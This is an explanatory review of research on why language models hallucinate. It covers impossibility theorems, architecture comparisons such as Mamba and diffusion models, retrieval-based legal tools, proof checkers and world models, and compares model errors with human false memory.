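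Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the argument to models that choose their output at random, as chatbots usually do. Their guarantee is weak. For a question with 1,000 possible answers, the proof shows only that the model has at least a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. They also claim to prove that a model can avoid errors completely by looking answers up. But they define the truth as whatever the outside source returns, so a model that repeats the source is right by definition. The proof can't show that a real database is accurate or complete.

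### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply to Xu and colleagues. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single ground-truth function that every program gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute this function, since a program that did would get it right. They object that a program can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely.

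A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make errors in use, if people hardly ever ask those questions. Suppose a machine picks a whole number at random, choosing 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the machine picks one of them less than once in a million draws on average.

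Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and whichever questions are common. The training questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable, though they note that it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable. There must also be enough examples, and to know in advance how many are enough, developers need some idea of how long the questions tend to be.

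The proof uses a very crude method, which the researchers don't suggest anyone should use. It memorises every example question with its answer and returns an empty answer to any other question. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so with enough examples it has seen almost everything that users will ask.

The memoriser can need an impossible amount of data. 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case the memoriser needs even more examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. To succeed with a realistic amount of data, a learner has to exploit regularities in real language, such as the fact that most strings of letters are not questions.

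The theorem therefore shows that the diagonal argument is a poor explanation of the hallucinations that trouble users, which must come from the data, the algorithm or a lack of computing power. It doesn't guarantee that hallucinations will disappear. The theorem is compatible with the statistical bound for arbitrary facts, because fewer facts appear only once as the training data includes more examples from a fixed distribution. But a low probability of error gives little protection against someone who looks for questions that a model gets wrong, since those questions don't come from the usual distribution.

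### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

The diagonal argument can use truths contrived for the proof. Bastounis and colleagues make a more surprising claim about consistent reasoning, which means solving a problem correctly however it is worded. They claim that a program that attempts consistent reasoning and always gives an answer will make errors, even on problems that another program could solve without error if each came in only one wording.

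Their example is a patient called Jen, who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. She wants to finish as soon as possible, so the task is to choose durations x₁ and x₂, neither negative, that minimise x₁ + x₂ while keeping a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ equal to 1. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the first treatment alone takes 10 seconds and the second alone takes 2. Any mixture takes longer than 2 seconds, so Jen should have only the second treatment.

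| First rate | Second rate | Best duration of first treatment | Best duration of second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/2 | 0 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0 seconds | about 1.996 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.499 | 2 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | anything from 0 to 2 seconds | the rest of the 2 seconds |

The slightest difference between the rates makes one treatment the only right choice. If the rates are equal, every split is right.

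This would still be easy if the question gave the rates as ordinary fractions. Bastounis and colleagues instead let the question describe each rate by a program, following Turing's definition of a computable number. For any whole number n, the program returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the rate. One program for the rate 1/2 might always return 1/2, while another might return 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. These programs count as different wordings of the same number. The theorem is about this kind of rewording, which is much stranger than the pair "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" that the paper uses to introduce consistent reasoning.

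A solver can run both programs to get closer and closer approximations of the two rates. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, it can tell which is larger by n = 4, when each approximation is within 1/16 of the true rate. If they differ by only one billionth, it may need to continue to about n = 32. If they are equal, it can never confirm this, because closer approximations could always reveal a smaller difference.

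Part I of the theorem states that a program can solve all the problems in a suitable collection if each has only one wording. Such a collection contains just one problem with equal rates. The programmer can store that question with a correct answer. For every other question, the program compares approximations of the rates until it finds the larger one.

Part II removes the restriction on wording. Infinitely many programs describe the rate 1/2, and the solver cannot reliably recognise them all. Any solver that accepts every wording will therefore fail infinitely often, and if it always gives a plausible answer, it will hallucinate infinitely often.

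The questions that the solver fails on contain its own code. In a simplified version, the first rate is 1/2, and the program for the second rate runs a copy of the solver on this same question. The program returns 1/2 until the solver answers. If the solver recommends mainly the first treatment, the program makes the second rate slightly higher, so only the second treatment is right. If the solver gives any other answer, the program makes the second rate slightly lower, so only the first treatment is right. The solver is wrong in both cases. If it never answers, the rates are equal, and it has failed on a question to which any split was a correct answer. More memory or computing time wouldn't help, because the program would wait longer.

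Because each of these questions has to include the solver's code, its length depends on the length of that code. For any number N, Bastounis and colleagues can write down N questions that the AI gets wrong, each with

length(question) ≤ length(AI) + ε + log N

where ε is at most 3,300 characters if the programming language is MATLAB. To get a trillion such questions, each needs to be at most 3,312 characters longer than the AI's code. (The paper also prints 3,012 in one place, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

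Part III is about detecting errors. Suppose the solver recommends the first treatment, and an infallible source gives the second as a correct answer. The solver has made a mistake if the rates differ, but not if they are equal. So even a checker that has a correct answer must determine whether the rates are equal. Any checker that always reaches a verdict will be wrong infinitely often.

Random choices don't help the checker either. If its verdict were right with probability above 1/2 on every question, another program could try all possible coin tosses and adopt the verdict that came up in more than half of them. That program would always be right, which is impossible.

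The theorem proved by Bastounis and colleagues rules out a checker that does better than a coin flip on every possible question, including questions built to defeat it. A checker could still be right on 95 percent of the questions that people actually ask, and be well calibrated on them. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an AGI cannot be "almost sure" and will either know that it is right or be no more certain than a coin flip.

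Part IV is about explanations, meaning proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics. For some question with equal rates, a solver can have a correct answer that nobody can prove correct from these axioms. The trick from part II also produces such a question. Instead of running the solver, the program for the second rate searches through all possible proofs. If it finds a proof that some answer to this question is correct, it changes the rate to make that answer wrong. As long as the axioms are consistent, it will never find one. The rates are therefore equal and every split is right, but the axioms don't prove this for any particular split. This argument explains why every split is right by assuming that the axioms are consistent, so people may still be able to explain an answer that has no proof in this sense.

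Part V avoids this problem by giving the AI a time limit along with the question. If the AI determines which rate is larger before the time runs out, it answers "I know" and gives the solution with a proof. Otherwise it answers "I don't know". It is never wrong, and if the rates differ, it finds the solution when given enough time. If the rates are equal, it always answers "I don't know", even though this is the only problem in the collection that any split would solve.

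The "I don't know" function assigns 1 to every question that the AI will answer if it has enough time and 0 to the rest. Here it is 1 exactly when the rates differ. No program can compute this function, but a program can approach it from below by starting at 0 and switching to 1 once it finds a difference. Mathematicians call this class of problems Σ₁. A 1 is final, but a 0 might still change, so the AI has to give up at some point without knowing whether more time would have produced an answer.

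Bastounis and colleagues prove that any AI that is never wrong must implicitly compute a function of this type, and they say modern chatbots don't. They suggest building such a function for one narrow kind of problem at a time, and having the chatbot call it whenever the prompt shows that the question is of that kind.

### How much the paradox matters in practice

Under the theorem, an answer is wrong if the durations are wrong, however little harm the error does. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.501 and the solver picks the first treatment, Jen loses about 0.004 seconds. A program that treats nearly equal rates as equal can always find a schedule as close to the best as the user wants. Asking for such a schedule is more sensible and removes the difficulty in the paper's own example, though it may not do so for every problem the theorem covers.

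The guaranteed errors also require extremely long questions. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one character per parameter, the question would be as long as two million novels. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs to contain only the code that handles basic arithmetic, which would typically be a tiny part of an AGI. That may be true of ordinary software, but developers can't neatly separate the arithmetic from the rest of a neural network.

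The argument that an AGI must accept questions of any length uses the example of a very long string of zeros that ends in a 1. A person with a scrollbar can find the last digit however long the string is, but does so by skipping almost all of the text. Reading a trillion characters at 1,000 a minute would take about 1,900 years, so a human-level system could fail if it had to read a question that long in full, and still do as well as any person.

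They also tried versions of the dosage problem on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude. The chatbots were right about one example and wrong about another, and they couldn't reliably check a suggested answer. The test consisted of a few short questions, and developers have since replaced those models. The questions didn't contain the models' code, so the mistakes were ordinary reasoning errors, which the proof doesn't predict or explain.

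*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adopts the "I don't know" function as a goal for benchmarks but does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that current models reason consistently. This caution is reasonable, though the formal version of part II also covers inconsistent programs. The main obstacle to applying the theorem to today's chatbots is the kind of question it requires.

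### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A system that avoids errors by abstaining may have to abstain on questions that a person could answer. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a result of this kind, that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* by a group of people if each of them assumes that it is accurate. It is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

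To see why, suppose a system A judges whether programs always stop, and a program G runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G always stops, G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once. An accurate A therefore can't output that G always stops, so G stops. People who trust A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always stops, but A can't output that conclusion without being wrong. This version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices, and the full proof drops both assumptions.

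The limit also applies to whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that doesn't stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. The limit remains even if the system's stated probabilities can be off by up to 25 percentage points. There is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 percent and on which the system always abstains. This version assumes that the system itself always finishes.

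The result depends heavily on its definition of human-level, which disqualifies a system for leaving even one puzzle unsolved. Under the well-educated-adult standard, a system could abstain on any number of programs like G and still count as human-level AGI. The role of trust is also odd, because trusting a system doesn't change it but gives people the assumption they need for their proof. As far as this argument goes, an accurate system could therefore be human-level only until somebody trusted it.

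A second AI that assumed A was accurate could work out that G stops, as a person could, so the gap doesn't separate machines from people. Somebody could then write a similar program about the second AI. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and that a system with this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### From the theorems to human-level AGI

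People face the same kind of trap. If somebody asks Anna, "Will you answer no to this question?" and allows her only yes or no, either answer she gives will be wrong. Everyone else in the room can see what the right answer would have been as soon as she speaks. Nobody would conclude from this that Anna lacks human-level intelligence.

The theorems apply to people only if a program could simulate human reasoning. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no program could, because people can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove. Panigrahy and Sharan mention the main objection, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. If the theorems apply to people, a machine can match human performance while still being subject to them. If Lucas and Penrose are right, no program could match people on every problem, but one might still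 do about as well across the tests that define human-level AGI.

The theorems imply that any new architecture will get some questions wrong if it runs as a computer program, accepts every question and always answers. But they don't give an error rate for ordinary questions or explain why a chatbot invents court cases. A redesign could remove every error that users have complained about so far and still leave the errors that the theorems prove unavoidable.

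Bastounis and colleagues get from the theorem to "human-like fallibility" in any AGI by arguing that an AGI must pass the Turing test and that passing it requires consistent reasoning. Neither claim is part of the theorem. People sometimes answer the same question differently when it is reworded, so a machine could pass for a person without being perfectly consistent. People also say "I don't know", and a machine that imitated them would too.

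The theorem shows that programs that always answer are fallible, but it doesn't show that their errors follow a human pattern. The paper doesn't compare the questions a machine fails on with the questions people get wrong. The machine's failing questions depend on its code, so two AGIs with different code would fail on different ones. Bastounis and colleagues liken this to different people being unable to solve different problems. The analogy is not close, because a person's mistakes usually have nothing to do with questions that contain a description of that person's brain. Someone given a dosage problem with millions of pages of code attached would probably give up, much as the AI in part V does when its time runs out.

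## Changing the design and seeing whether the errors remain

Researchers have to build a redesigned system and compare it with a transformer to find out how often it would make ordinary mistakes, because the impossibility theorems don't predict this. In a fair comparison, both models are about the same size, learn from the same text with the same tokenizer and objective, use about the same amount of computation, and are scored the same way. Companies rarely release such pairs, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

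### Replacing attention

The state-space model Mamba replaces attention, the part of a transformer that uses information from earlier tokens, with a running summary of fixed size. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares five Mamba models with five transformers from the Pythia family, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, though some training settings differed.

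The largest Pythia and the largest Mamba each answered 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly, and both got 182 of the same questions wrong. This fits the view that invented facts don't come from attention, but the test was too hard to show much. On 111 easier facts, such as capital cities, the largest Mamba got 103 right and the largest Pythia 95. In another comparison on these facts, a Mamba got 97 right and a slightly larger Pythia only 27. That Pythia also did worse than a smaller Pythia, so its score may partly reflect how well the models handled the question format.

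Sadi and colleagues then planted a false version of each easy fact, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, in a text of 9 or 31 lines. The largest Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the largest Mamba in 566. At 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia repeated it in 648 cases and Mamba in 186. The gap remained for facts that both models had got right without the text, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain it. Mamba simply failing to read the planted line doesn't explain it either, because when the largest Mamba didn't know a fact, it found the true answer in a 31-line text in 7 of 8 cases.

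The researchers conclude that attention retrieves whatever is in the text without checking it. But each prompt began with two worked examples that included an instruction to answer based only on the text, so a model that answers "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" is following that instruction. The experiment therefore shows that architecture affects how much a model relies on its prompt, but it does not show which architecture makes fewer mistakes.

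*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared many more models on 20 tasks. Overall, neither transformers nor models with Mamba-like layers hallucinated more, but results differed on individual tasks. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the transformer Falcon scored 17.5 and FalconMamba 0.7. On MemoTrap, where models must give a well-known proverb an unusual ending, FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9.

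These models were trained on different data. The PopQA result is also odd, because FalconMamba's average over all the question-answering tasks, including PopQA, was higher than Falcon's. PopQA counted only exact matches, so FalconMamba may have lost points for its wording.

The MemoTrap result also seems to contradict Sadi and colleagues' finding that Mamba models followed the prompt less closely than transformers did. The difference in length may be the reason, since a MemoTrap prompt is very short, while the planted line in Sadi and colleagues' test could be 30 lines back, and the Mamba models repeated it less often in longer texts. Neither paper tests this explanation.

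Huang and colleagues also ran a better controlled experiment. They took the transformer Llama 3 8B, replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers, and trained the new layers on ordinary text. For comparison, they retrained the same share of attention layers from scratch. "Factuality" measures whether answers are true, and "faithfulness" measures whether they stick to the given text or instructions. Both are scored out of 100. The last column shows scores after instruction tuning, which is post-training on examples of requests and good answers.

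| Layers changed | New layers | Factuality | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Attention | 43.2 | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| 25% | Mamba | 42.9 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| 50% | Attention | 39.0 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| 50% | Mamba | 39.1 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

The type of layer made almost no difference to factuality. Mamba layers raised faithfulness by about 4 points, but that lead disappeared once both versions had the same instruction tuning. This is the best evidence here that replacing attention would not stop a model from inventing facts. It isn't conclusive, because at least half of the attention layers stayed in place and every version started with what Llama 3 had already learned.

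Replacing attention can also add errors. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites studies in which Mamba models lost information over long texts, and a proof that there is a limit to how long a text they can recall from. If a model's internal summary of a contract loses a clause, the model may get the contract wrong even though the clause was in the prompt.

### Writing in a different order

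Critics of token-by-token writing expect early mistakes to lead to later ones. Sadi and colleagues tested this on 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent.

But a different wrong fact worked about as well as the right one. When the researchers asked each question again on its own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly. The models usually made the first mistake because they lacked the knowledge, and changing the order of writing could not supply it.

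Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, so they don't have to write from left to right. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) compared two of them with ordinary models. LLaDA-8B resembles Llama 3 8B in structure and size but was trained on different data. Dream-7B is a better match for Qwen2.5-7B, because its developers started with that model's trained network and trained it further as a diffusion model.

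Both diffusion models did worse than the models they were compared with, LLaDA against Llama and Dream against Qwen. On short questions based on Wikipedia, LLaDA hallucinated in 95.1 percent of the answers it attempted and Llama in 85.9 percent. Dream's rate was 92.5 percent and Qwen's 89.1 percent. On questions about things that don't exist, Dream failed to detect the problem 98.5 percent of the time and Qwen 94.1 percent.

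One reason may be that these models can't change a word once they have filled it in, so an early mistake still affects the rest of the text. They also made a new kind of mistake. Dream sometimes switched to an unrelated subject, such as a coding tutorial, apparently because it had already filled in a common word from that subject later in the text. Guo and Tan found such switches in 58 percent of the faulty Dream outputs they classified. LLaDA more often left meaningless fragments.

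These results don't prove that diffusion is inherently less reliable. The researchers tested base models on longer blocks of blanks than the developers had trained them for, and giving Dream more steps improved its long answers. Newer methods let a diffusion model revise its words, but Guo and Tan did not test them. Switching to diffusion also changes the training objective, so even comparing models with identical data and size wouldn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

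Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did match the data and computing effort, training both models on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories. The diffusion model wrote more varied openings but made occasional grammatical mistakes. The paper's findings concern speed and variety, not factual accuracy, and made-up stories would be a poor test of accuracy anyway.

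Diffusion models are less prone to the reversal curse, but autoregressive models can be made less prone to it too. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised one such model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50 percent by changing only its training data.

### Looking up the answer

Retrieval changes the model's input without changing the network. A search program finds documents related to the user's question, and the software adds them to the prompt. The model can then take the answer from the prompt instead of relying on what it learned in training. If an error comes from missing knowledge, it should disappear whenever the search finds the right document.

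Legal research is a good place to test this, because the publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters already have large databases of court decisions. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to the publishers' tools in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent accurately and hallucinated on a little over one in six. Westlaw's tool answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated on a third. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but left more than 60 percent of the questions without a complete answer, so nearly half of the answers it did give contained a hallucination.

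All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. But GPT-4 responded to more of the questions than Westlaw's tool or Ask Practical Law AI, and the answers those two gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Magesh and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly, for any false statement or any false claim that a source supports a point. Their examples include a few plain inventions, such as a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist, but many others are closer to reasoning errors. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court decided. It also wrote that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

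A search can also return an outdated or irrelevant document. Sadi and colleagues found that all but the smallest transformers repeated a falsehood from a 31-line text at least 93 percent of the time, even when they had learned the correct fact. Such a model won't reliably use what it has learned to correct a bad search result. Lexis+ AI made a related mistake when it presented a decision as good law while citing the case that had overruled it.

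LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes how LexisNexis moved from advertising "hallucination-free" citations to promising fewer hallucinations. One party in a US case had quoted the original claim to explain why they used the tool, and the lawyer later received a $3,500 fine.

The 2024 error rates may overstate how often today's products make errors. As LLRX points out, the study came before Lexis' Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Vals AI's *VLAIR* has figures from July 2025 for three other legal tools and for ChatGPT with web search. When they gave an answer, the legal tools scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80 percent. Scores were on average 14 points lower when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

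These figures can't be compared with the earlier hallucination rates to measure progress, because the questions and scoring were different, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and any company could withdraw its product before publication. But the problem remains in the newer products. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a case in April 2026 after he used CoCounsel to prepare two briefs that contained quotations found in no legal authority.

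Retrieval can therefore supply missing facts, but the model may still misinterpret them. A new architecture might make fewer such mistakes, but there is little evidence of that so far. In the Llama 3 experiment, versions with attention and Mamba layers scored within 1.5 points of each other on reading comprehension, both before and after instruction tuning.

### Checking proofs by machine

A proof checker such as Lean's can reject a reasoning error even if nobody knows what caused it. The model may make as many false steps as before, but the checker won't accept a proof that contains one. If the model never finds a valid proof, the user gets no theorem rather than a false one.

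The checker doesn't test whether the theorem expresses what the user meant. Suppose a user mistakenly asks about prime numbers that are even and greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so Lean would accept a proof that all of them equal 7. Ordinary notation can also mislead. For natural numbers, which have no negative values, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula about subtraction may mean something different from its textbook version.

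Before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated them into Lean by hand. A language model can do the translation instead, but then somebody has to check it. Checking the translation is usually easier than checking the proof, because the statement is much shorter.

Outside mathematics, the premises can be wrong too. A checker could confirm that a tenant must leave in June if the lease ends in June, but it couldn't confirm when the lease ends. A model that invented the date could produce a valid proof of a false conclusion.

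### World models

LeCun wants to replace both the architecture and the training objective. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns an input x, such as the first seconds of a video, into a list of numbers, Enc(x). It does the same with y, the seconds that follow. A second network, the predictor, then tries to work out Enc(y) from Enc(x) and from any action a that happens in between, such as a push by a robot arm. Training reduces the error

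‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. Training also needs a safeguard against a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every input the same numbers and the error is always zero.

A JEPA doesn't have to predict every pixel. If a glass is about to fall off a table, the model can learn that it will break without predicting where each piece will land. A system can also use a JEPA as a world model for planning. It tries out different actions in the model and picks the ones whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

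In his interview with Fridman, LeCun described how a language system might search for a good answer among these abstract representations and then use a fairly simple autoregressive decoder to put it into words. It could search longer on harder questions, which would remove the fixed limit on computation per token. It could also discard a bad answer before writing any of it.

This would not give the system facts that its training data lacked. It might even make some facts harder to learn, because a JEPA leaves out details that it can't predict. That works well for pieces of glass, but somebody's birthday is also a detail that nothing else predicts. The designers could add a separate memory for such facts, but the system might still guess when the memory had no entry if its training rewarded guessing.

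Published results for JEPAs mostly concern images, video and robots. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and move objects. Another Meta model, VL-JEPA, answers questions about images. On tests of whether it reports objects that aren't in the picture, it did about as well as some older models that write token by token, although it was smaller. This is promising for efficiency, but it doesn't show that JEPAs avoid hallucination.

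LeCun has since left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs to develop world models. No one, including AMI Labs, appears to have published a matched comparison of a JEPA and a language model on birthdays, references or legal questions, so LeCun's argument about how the design should affect these errors appears to be untested.

### Storing facts separately

Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit records, rules or logic. Such a system might store "Valentina Tereshkova" in one field of a record and "first woman in space" in another. A program could search either field, so the reversal curse would not arise. An editor could correct the record without retraining the network. If no record existed, the search would return nothing, which is a clearer reason to abstain than a low probability.

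Somebody still has to fill the database. If a program extracts the records from text, it can misread a sentence or copy a falsehood. The system also has to turn the user's question into the right search, and it can't find a fact that nobody has recorded.

The legal research tools are a partial test of Marcus's idea, because they keep court decisions outside the network and still misreport them. Marcus could fairly reply that a collection of decisions isn't a database of facts, and that an ordinary language model wrote the answers. But Magesh and colleagues point out that legal opinions don't divide neatly into separate facts. Lawyers would have to agree on what a decision held before anyone could record it, and they often don't.

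AlphaProof shows that a neural network and a symbolic program can work very well together, but in formal mathematics people have stated the rules exactly. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for general knowledge. It would require two systems that learn from the same text, one that stores facts in its network and one that builds a searchable database.

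## Comparing the errors with those people make

People are the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and they also make false statements with complete confidence. If their errors closely match those of language models, the cause may be less the transformer architecture than learning from limited experience, and a human-level system of any design might make the same errors. But similar errors can have different causes, and researchers disagree about how similar these errors are and what causes them.

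### Reconstructed memories

In a StarTalk interview from February 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Geoffrey Hinton argued that people and chatbots confabulate in much the same way, and that confabulation makes chatbots "much more like people, not less like people". He said that the brain has no filing cabinet of past events. Experience changes the strengths of the connections between brain cells, and a person remembering an event uses those connections to construct a plausible version of it. That version will be fairly accurate if the event happened this morning, but if it happened years ago, the person will mix right and wrong details and may be no more confident of the right ones. A language model also stores what it has learned as connection strengths and constructs its answers from them.

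His example is John Dean, former counsel to President Richard Nixon. In June 1973, Dean told a Senate committee how the White House had covered up its part in the Watergate burglary. His opening statement ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". It then emerged that Nixon had been secretly recording the conversations in his office. In *John Dean's Memory*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with transcripts of the recordings.

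Dean's account of the start of the first meeting, on 15 September 1972, was almost entirely wrong. He testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job and was pleased that the indictments had stopped at a minor figure. The transcript of those opening minutes contains none of this. Dean also remembered warning Nixon that the cover-up might unravel, but he had actually told Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Under questioning, he at first avoided claiming to know Nixon's exact words, but then wrongly claimed to remember some of them.

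Dean remembered the first hour of the second meeting, in March 1973, much better, having spent it giving Nixon a report he had prepared in advance. He forgot most of what followed. He did remember Nixon saying repeatedly that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars' blackmail demands, but he placed this in a meeting eight days earlier.

Neisser believes that Dean was trying to tell the truth. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the trials that followed confirmed what Dean had said about the people involved. Neisser argues that a memory of one conversation can stand for a whole series of them. Dean had drawn a correct theme from many meetings and expressed it in events that never happened.

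A language model may invent a court case in a similar way, by blending many real decisions, and the result may even state the law correctly. It still doesn't help a judge, who needs a case that exists. The comparison with Dean is also limited, because most of his errors made his role seem larger or wiser than it was, and language models, as Marcus points out, have no egos or financial interests to distort their answers.

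Dean's testimony supports Hinton's point less well than he suggests. Hinton told StarTalk that Dean placed people in meetings they hadn't attended, but Neisser's study reports no such mistake. Neisser also guessed that Dean relied on reconstruction more than usual, because he was ambitious and so much depended on his testimony. One witness's errors also can't show how often people in general invent things.

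Laboratory experiments are more useful for that, because the researchers know what happened. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, gave people lists of 12 words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that were all related to a word missing from the list, in this case "sleep". When participants recalled a list straight afterwards, they included the missing word 40 percent of the time. In a second experiment with more lists, the figure was 55 percent, and on a later test participants said they recognised the missing words about as often as words that had been on the lists. They had no stake in the result, so people can make this kind of error without having Dean's personality.

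### A chicken named Henrietta

Hinton had made the same argument earlier, using Marcus as his example of a person who confabulates. Marcus describes the output of language models as pastiche. Hinton replied that the models can't be pasting text together because they don't store any text, so in Hinton's view Marcus was making up how they work.

Marcus replies in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* that pastiche was only ever an analogy. He adds that models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text almost word for word, as the *New York Times* showed with about a hundred examples in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Hinton's picture of pure reconstruction is therefore incomplete, though people can also reproduce what they have rehearsed. Dean, for example, quoted his remark about a "cancer" on the presidency almost exactly, having prepared it and used it repeatedly.

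Marcus's main objection is that "humans rarely make things up wholesale". ChatGPT once stated that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He does not, and says he has never met anyone who would make up something like that except as a joke. He suspects the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings* explains how Henrietta came about. Tim Spalding had asked ChatGPT to write a biography of Marcus and to mention his pet. The idea that Marcus had a pet therefore came from Spalding, but ChatGPT supplied the chicken and the name.

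People can also invent whole events when someone they trust takes them for granted. Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, gave 24 people written descriptions of four childhood events that a relative had supposedly recalled. Three of the events had happened. The researchers had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five. Seven of the 24 remembered the false event at least in part when they first read about it, and six still did in later interviews.

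So Marcus's claim about people is too strong if it covers answers to misleading questions. But he is right that ChatGPT made its error with very little prompting. The participants were thinking about their own distant childhoods and had an account that appeared to come from a relative, and most still didn't remember being lost in the mall. ChatGPT needed only a request that mentioned a pet. A person who knew nothing about Marcus's home life would normally ask whether he had one.

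Some of this difference comes from abstention rather than memory. A biographer who doesn't know of any pet can omit the detail, and so could a chatbot that had learned to. Hinton's comparison explains why a network might produce a plausible falsehood when it answers, but not why it answers instead of omitting the detail.

### Logic and belief

Reasoning errors are easier to compare than memories, because researchers can give people and models the same problems. For example, the argument "all students read, some people who read are professors, therefore some students are professors" is invalid, because the professors who read may not be students. People are much more likely to accept the argument "all students read, some people who read write essays, therefore some students write essays", although it is invalid for the same reason. Psychologists call this a content effect, because people's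 answers depend on what the argument is about as well as its logic.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and language models on new problems of three kinds, written so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The models were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2, which developers have long since replaced.

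In the first task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Both usually chose correctly, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy.

The second task was to judge whether arguments like the one about students were valid. People and models both did worse here, and both were significantly more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. In an older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people did this about 90 percent of the time. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 relied mostly on whether the conclusion was believable. The larger PaLM 2 models and GPT-3.5 were better at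 recognising valid arguments but still accepted some invalid ones.

The third was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised more than 50 years ago. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. People often choose the D and the 3. In one study, even mathematics students and professional mathematicians got fewer than half of such problems right. People find the task easier if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

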